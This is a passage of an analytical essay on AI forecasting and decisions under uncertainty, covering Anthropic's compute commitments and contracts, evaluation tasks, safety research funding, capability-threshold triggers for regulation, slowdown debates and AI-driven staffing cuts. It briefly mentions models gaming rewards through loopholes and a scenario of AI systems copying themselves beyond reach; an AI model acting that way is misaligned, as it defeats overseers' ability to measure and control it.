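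Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam compared the companies' own models with extrapolations for those same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Anthropic, which hasn't published such data, may be ahead of both. Some of the tasks that employees set may also be impossible. If 15% are, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its measured task length very short. The gap is still too large to ignore, and four months of data are too few to establish a growth rate.

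### Why some people expect a longer wait

People often share the METR graph to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that inference, and METR itself gives reasons against it. An eight-hour time horizon compares the model with a capable newcomer who knows nothing about the project, whereas employees know a great deal about their work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and time horizons differ greatly between fields. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner that AI's uneven performance had led many people to push back their forecast dates, and that "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay complete change.

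Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that the most advanced AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards machines that outperform people at every task. Erdil could therefore agree with Lifland about next year's scores and still expect full automation many years later than Lifland does.

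In the survey of 2025 forecasts, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use someone's record on next year's benchmarks to decide whose date for full automation to trust. Separating the two groups would take forecasts about the use of AI in real work, scored over several years. The survey's revenue question was one of the few of that kind.

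## Which decisions about AI can rest on the direction alone?

Companies, governments and workers have to make decisions before they know whose date for full automation is right. Nearly all of them expect AI to become more capable and people to use it more. How much they can decide from that expectation alone depends on how long the preparation takes, whether they can undo it, and whether it is worse to be early or late.

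### Buying computers two years ahead

Anthropic has to build or reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why this is risky on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion, so two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of capacity to match and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

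| Growth per year from $10 billion | Revenue rate, end of October 2026 | Revenue rate, end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion yearly bill covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $68 billion | $1,000 billion | 100% |
| 8.9-fold | $62 billion | $800 billion | 80% |
| 5-fold | $38 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| 3-fold | $25 billion | $90 billion | 9% |

Amodei's fatal case is the second row, in which growth is 8.9-fold instead of tenfold. Nobody forecasts growth precisely enough to tell those two apart. The 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 underestimated the leading companies' revenue by almost half, even though they were looking only one year ahead.

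The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's other views. Amodei thinks AI could amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one or two years, and Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run one. Amodei answered that the technology and the revenue would arrive at different times. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought trillions in revenue might follow the breakthrough by one year, two, or at a stretch five. If the breakthrough came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had bought for 2027 would already be bankrupt. Patel objected that a rival willing to spend $1 trillion would pull ahead. Amodei agreed that it would gain something, but thought it might go bankrupt first.

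Some of Anthropic's rivals can survive being wrong for longer. Ma lists planned 2026 capital spending of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. All three have large businesses outside AI that can fund them while they wait, and Anthropic doesn't.

### What planning for the 10th percentile implies

In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The early-late cost model can translate that into a judgement about costs. For a quantity instead of a date, the rule is to buy the amount $Q$ at which

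$$P(\text{demand} < Q) = \frac{b}{b+h},$$

where $b$ is the cost of having one dollar's worth of capacity too little and $h$ the cost of having one dollar's worth too much.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. Leaving out staff and other costs, a missing dollar of capacity therefore loses about a dollar of profit ($b$), and an idle one wastes a dollar ($h$). Because these losses are about equal, the company should plan for median demand. Planning for the 10th percentile makes sense only if an idle dollar is nine times as bad as a missing one.

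Buying too much can be worse than buying too little because it can bankrupt a company. A company that buys too little makes less money this year but can buy more next year. Kelly's gambler bets only part of his money for the same reason, to avoid losing all of it.

Being able to rent extra capacity at short notice also lowers the target. If rented capacity costs 50% more than capacity ordered in advance, running short costs only an extra 50 cents per dollar of capacity, and the target falls to the 33rd percentile of demand. This holds only if capacity is available to rent when it's needed.

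### Demand came in far above the plan

By May 2026 Anthropic had run short of computing capacity. Amodei told a company conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, VentureBeat reported, but revenue and usage had tripled in the first quarter, a pace that would mean 80-fold growth in a year. Because of the shortage, Anthropic had to rent computers from Elon Musk, the owner of a rival AI developer (Fortune, 2026).

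Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company annualizes 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions to get this figure, so it is neither booked revenue nor a forecast. Still, it is well above the $68 billion that tenfold growth would have produced by then, so the growth Amodei had refused to bet on did occur, at least for ten months.

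Growth was uneven along the way. Calculated from the quarterly figures in Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, revenue grew 36-fold a year in the second quarter and 4.6-fold a year in the third. Nobody doubted the direction in either May or October, but someone ordering in May for 2028 would have had reason to expect growth at least as fast as the fastest in the table, while someone ordering in October would have had reason to plan for the 5-fold row.

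The filings also give an idea of the cost of buying too little. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

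Anthropic didn't disclose how large a premium it paid for computing, but *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), allows a rough estimate. Computing cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. If it had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less. Part of that difference may have paid for extra research, so the premium could be smaller.

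That is a lot of money, but it isn't ruinous. Losing customers who gave up and went to a competitor would add to the loss, though it wouldn't appear on any bill. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic did fall behind OpenAI in the third quarter, but attributes that mainly to its models rather than a lack of computers.

In Amodei's toy example on the podcast, buying too much computing has different consequences from buying too little. A company spends $100 billion on computing, using half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models. Its profit is $50 billion. If more customers come than expected, serving them takes capacity away from research, and profit rises. The company loses money if fewer come, but it has ample research capacity. A shortage of computing is therefore partly a loss of future models, which is harder to value in dollars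 than the rental bill.

### Contracts with a way out

Anthropic had meanwhile signed up for far more. Its commitments, nearly all for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the 10 November filing and run until 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic has to pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it.

Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn writes, and in June 2026 they had firm contracts for about $10.8 billion in services not yet delivered. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which would pass some of the risk to them.

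Cape Fear Advisors projected two revenue paths for the year to September 2027. On the slower path, revenue would be $81.7 billion, about what October's rate would bring in with no further growth, and the year's commitments would take 87% of it. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's pace, it would be $193.6 billion, and commitments would take 37%.

Anthropic's commitments are harder to cover over a longer period. If revenue never rose above October's rate, the company would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030, against commitments of $452 billion. It had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered new shares that would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Together these would cover the gap, but expenses other than computing, excluding the donation charge, cost about $23 billion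 a year at the third-quarter rate. With those included, the money would run out around the end of 2030. Anthropic could pay if revenue doubled within a year or two and then stopped growing. It therefore doesn't need tenfold growth, but it does need that doubling, which is a forecast of size and date as well as direction.

A company risks less on a forecast if it can end the contract early. Willison (2026) quotes the terms SpaceX published in May for its agreement with Anthropic: $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. Three years at that price come to $45 billion, but three months come to $3.75 billion. By November there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Anthropic couldn't give notice until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other.

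The right to cancel a contract can justify a higher price. Suppose a five-year contract costs $1 a year per unit of capacity and a cancellable one costs $1.50. If demand lasts, the cancellable contract costs $7.50 over five years and the fixed one costs $5. If demand vanishes after a year, the fixed contract still costs $5, while the cancellable one costs about $1.88 for 15 months. The cancellable contract is cheaper on average if the chance that demand vanishes is above 44%. Few people at Anthropic would put the chance that high, which fits the company's stated plan to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available.

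Anthropic could decline only part of a further $213.8 billion, out of a total that then stood at $895.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors quote the filing, which describes these arrangements as having "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". Those conditions include the supplier finding finance, buildings or permits, so some of the capacity may never exist. Anthropic hasn't published the split. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, so it gives almost no relief if demand drops soon.

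The conditions can also fail while customers are still queuing, if lenders stop financing data centres. Musk claimed on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, though he isn't neutral, as he is both a competitor and a supplier. If he was right, some of Anthropic's long-term capacity could fall through while SpaceX kept the right to reclaim its capacity on 90 days' notice, perhaps to train its own models.

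Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Epoch AI describes deals in which Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, because both profit from selling more chips. This makes borrowing cheaper by moving part of the potential loss from lenders to suppliers.

Anthropic's two-step approach to leasing data centres may be the most useful arrangement. It secures space early and puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Buildings take longest to arrange, and chips go out of date. Level 3 did much the same when it laid empty pipes so that it could add fibre later.

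The direction alone is close to useless for decisions about buying computing capacity, because everyone in the industry expects the same trend. A buyer also needs a low-percentile forecast of demand two years out, an estimate of the price of renting capacity at short notice, and enough cash to survive if it buys before the demand arrives.

### Tests and safety research

Safety work often has a long lead time too, but it costs so little in comparison that the direction of the trend can be enough to justify it. For example, long tasks for measuring AI are in short supply, and in January 2026 METR still had to estimate how long people take to complete most of its longest ones.

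Suppose an evaluator wanted 30 tasks that each take a person a month, or 160 hours, with five people attempting each one. That is 24,000 hours, or 12 years of one person's work. At $100 an hour it would cost $2.4 million, about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on short-term computing in one quarter. Time is a harder constraint than money. If finding the people, writing the tasks and checking the scoring takes a year, and leading models go from week-long to month-long tasks in seven months, an evaluator who starts now will be five months late.

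A forecast of when the tasks would become too short would not have changed the decision to create longer ones. Anyone who had seen METR's first chart in March 2025 knew that it would happen. If progress had then stalled, the longer tasks would have gone unused, at a loss of a few million dollars. Like surveying the pipeline's route, creating them was cheap enough to do without knowing the date.

Relying on the direction alone is riskier in AI safety research, because early researchers have to guess what the systems will look like. In the 2000s and early 2010s, much of the theory was about machines that pursued an explicit goal written by their programmers. The strongest systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and nobody writes their goals down in that form. Some of the theory may still apply to later systems, but it was of little use to researchers who wanted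 practical methods for the ones that arrived first.

Other early work has stayed relevant. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described systems that earn their reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. METR now has to check its results for models that do this. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

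The difference seems to be how much each project assumed about the design. A problem that any system trained by reward could have will remain if the architecture changes, but a proof about one kind of machine may no longer apply. Suppose a project costs $2 million and there is a one in five chance that the kind of system it assumes will ever exist. It is worth funding if its results would be worth more than $10 million in that case, which isn't a demanding condition for a serious safety problem. A funder who doesn't know when the technology will arrive can therefore back many such projects, as Gwern advises for technologies that might be too early, and expect most of them to produce nothing useful.

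An inexpensive project can still do harm, though. Training on human judgements also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and some people who worry about AI argue that this sped up the AI race. Starting a project like that early could bring the danger forward, a risk that the research budget doesn't include.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

A government that wants to regulate dangerous AI has to choose between acting on thin evidence and acting late. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. But if capabilities jump while a government waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or protection may no longer be possible. According to the report, early warning systems that trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk appears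 could ease the dilemma, as could requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before a release.

A warning system of this kind is a trigger like the Thames planners', but for AI. A developer commits in advance to add stronger safeguards, or to stop, when a model passes a test of some dangerous ability. The commitment doesn't depend on a date, so people who expect the ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 can both agree to it. If the ability never comes, the developer only has to do the testing.

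Anthropic has had commitments of this type since 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people build biological and other weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, though it hadn't established this. In November 2026 it added a warning to an investor filing, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" another threshold, its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

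A trigger has to leave time for the response, and AI makes this harder than a rising sea does, because the measure grows exponentially. If the dangerous level is $T$, the safeguards take $L$ months to build and the measure doubles every $D$ months, the trigger has to sit at

$$T \times 2^{-L/D}.$$

Nobody has established that any particular task time horizon is dangerous. Suppose the dangerous level is a year's work, or 2,000 hours.

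| Time to build the safeguards | Trigger if the measure doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,486 hours | 1,122 hours |
| 6 months | 1,104 hours | 630 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 198 hours |

If a regulator set the trigger at 610 hours using the long-run pace, and progress then followed the faster recent pace, the regulator would have about six months for a job that takes twelve. So a regulator can set a trigger without forecasting a date, but still needs an estimate of the pace, or at least an upper limit on it.

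Measurement error also shortens the lead time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that gap equals almost nine months of progress. A regulator who waits until even the low end of the range has passed the trigger will probably be late. That is a reason to copy the "can't rule it out" standard of 2025, although some safeguards will then come early.

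Developers mostly write their own thresholds and run many of the tests themselves, and crossing a threshold can cost them money. Outside evaluators help, but METR's assessment of Anthropic was published with much of its evidence blacked out at the company's request. The commitment also depends on the company's willingness to keep it when a rival hasn't made one. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic accepts evaluators embedded in the company but will slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if its AI doesn't learn to improve itself.

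### Slow down, or build defences?

In July and again in November 2026, the AI Futures Project called for AI development to slow down. By November, its team expected AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary, probably in 2027. If the team is right, companies may soon have systems that improve faster than anyone can test them, and a government that waits to prepare until this is obvious will have months at most. A government can end a slowdown that proves unnecessary, but nobody can take back a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

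*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools however quickly the tools improve. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few developers who must never make a mistake. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society absorb shocks whatever AI turns out to do. Better computer security, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting would all be worthwhile however fast AI changes the world.

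Those who want a slowdown can reply that resilience takes years to build, and a slowdown would provide those years. They can also say that slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is no protection if the danger begins inside the AI companies, which adopt their own models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the more dramatic scenarios by arguing that intelligence alone gives a system little power in the world and that people can keep control by limiting what they allow it to do, but a company that hands its research over to AI is testing both claims.

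The dispute is partly about dates, but agreeing on a date wouldn't end it. People who favour slowing down think being a year late is vastly worse than being a year early. If it is 19 times worse, then under the cost formula they should act as soon as the chance of trouble reaches 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think acting early would also do serious harm, some of it lasting. If the two errors are equally bad, a 5% chance is far too low to justify acting. A general slowdown is among the most expensive precautions in AI policy, so neither the direction of the trend nor a reliable median date is enough to decide whether to adopt one.

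The two camps nevertheless agree on some measures. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published jointly in November 2025, they supported transparency, outside audits and reporting by AI companies, and said governments should build the capacity to follow what the industry is doing. They also agreed that an intelligence explosion in secret would be bad. None of these measures depends on whether the decisive year is 2027 or 2047.

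The same goes for building the ability to slow AI development, as opposed to deciding to slow it. A pause works only if each participant can check that the others are keeping to it, and inspectors, chip records and treaties take years to set up. A government that is undecided about a pause could start on those now to keep the option open, much as the Thames planners hold on to land for a barrier they may not build. Opponents will suspect, reasonably, that a government with these measures in place will be tempted to pause. But the measures would also let a government end a pause with some confidence about what the other participants had done during it.

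### Cutting staff and hiring them back

Employers who expect AI to do more of their work can act on that forecast within weeks, and some have learned just as quickly that they had acted too early. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, said the jobs had not been redundant, and let the workers stay.

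Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a larger and more ambiguous case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, which was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by its own count, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, largely because it stopped replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

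It didn't go back to its old size, however, and the assistant kept most of its work. Siemiatkowski was right that software would take over much of customer service, but wrong about how much of it customers would accept in 2024. Much as with the radiologists, people kept the conversations in which they mattered most.

Both employers could fix the mistake because a customer service agent takes weeks to train. Suppose dismissing an agent saves $40,000 a year if the software can do the job, and loses $60,000 in rehiring, retraining and lost customers if it can't. The employer should dismiss the agent only if the chance that the software can do the job now is above 60%. Knowing that the software will get better doesn't help the employer estimate that chance, because the software could be improving even if the chance were 10%.

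A manager needs to know less to freeze hiring. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a department of 1,000 shrinks to 800 after one year and 640 after two without dismissals, and the manager can resume hiring in any month when the queue grows. Like the clinic's evening sessions, a freeze is a small, reversible step. Klarna's staff shrank by about a fifth a year in this way, which probably made its correction cheaper than it would have been after mass dismissals.

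A hiring freeze stops being reversible when the job takes years to learn. Imagine a company with 100 senior engineers. Ten retire each year and are replaced by ten juniors who have finished six years of training. If the company expects AI to do the work and stops hiring juniors for three years, it saves 30 salaries and has no shortage at first. But from year seven there are no newly trained engineers to replace those who retire, and by the end of year nine only 70 senior engineers are left. If the company turns out to need 100, hiring juniors again in year four won't prevent the shortage. It could hire experienced engineers from other companies, unless those companies had also frozen hiring because of the same forecast.

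Someone choosing a career can rest the decision to learn AI tools on the direction alone, because learning them takes a few weeks and is useful at almost any pace of progress. Whether to start or give up ten years of training is harder, because a person can't spread the risk over many careers. That decision depends on what employers will want in the 2030s and after, which can't be predicted just from the agreed direction of AI progress.
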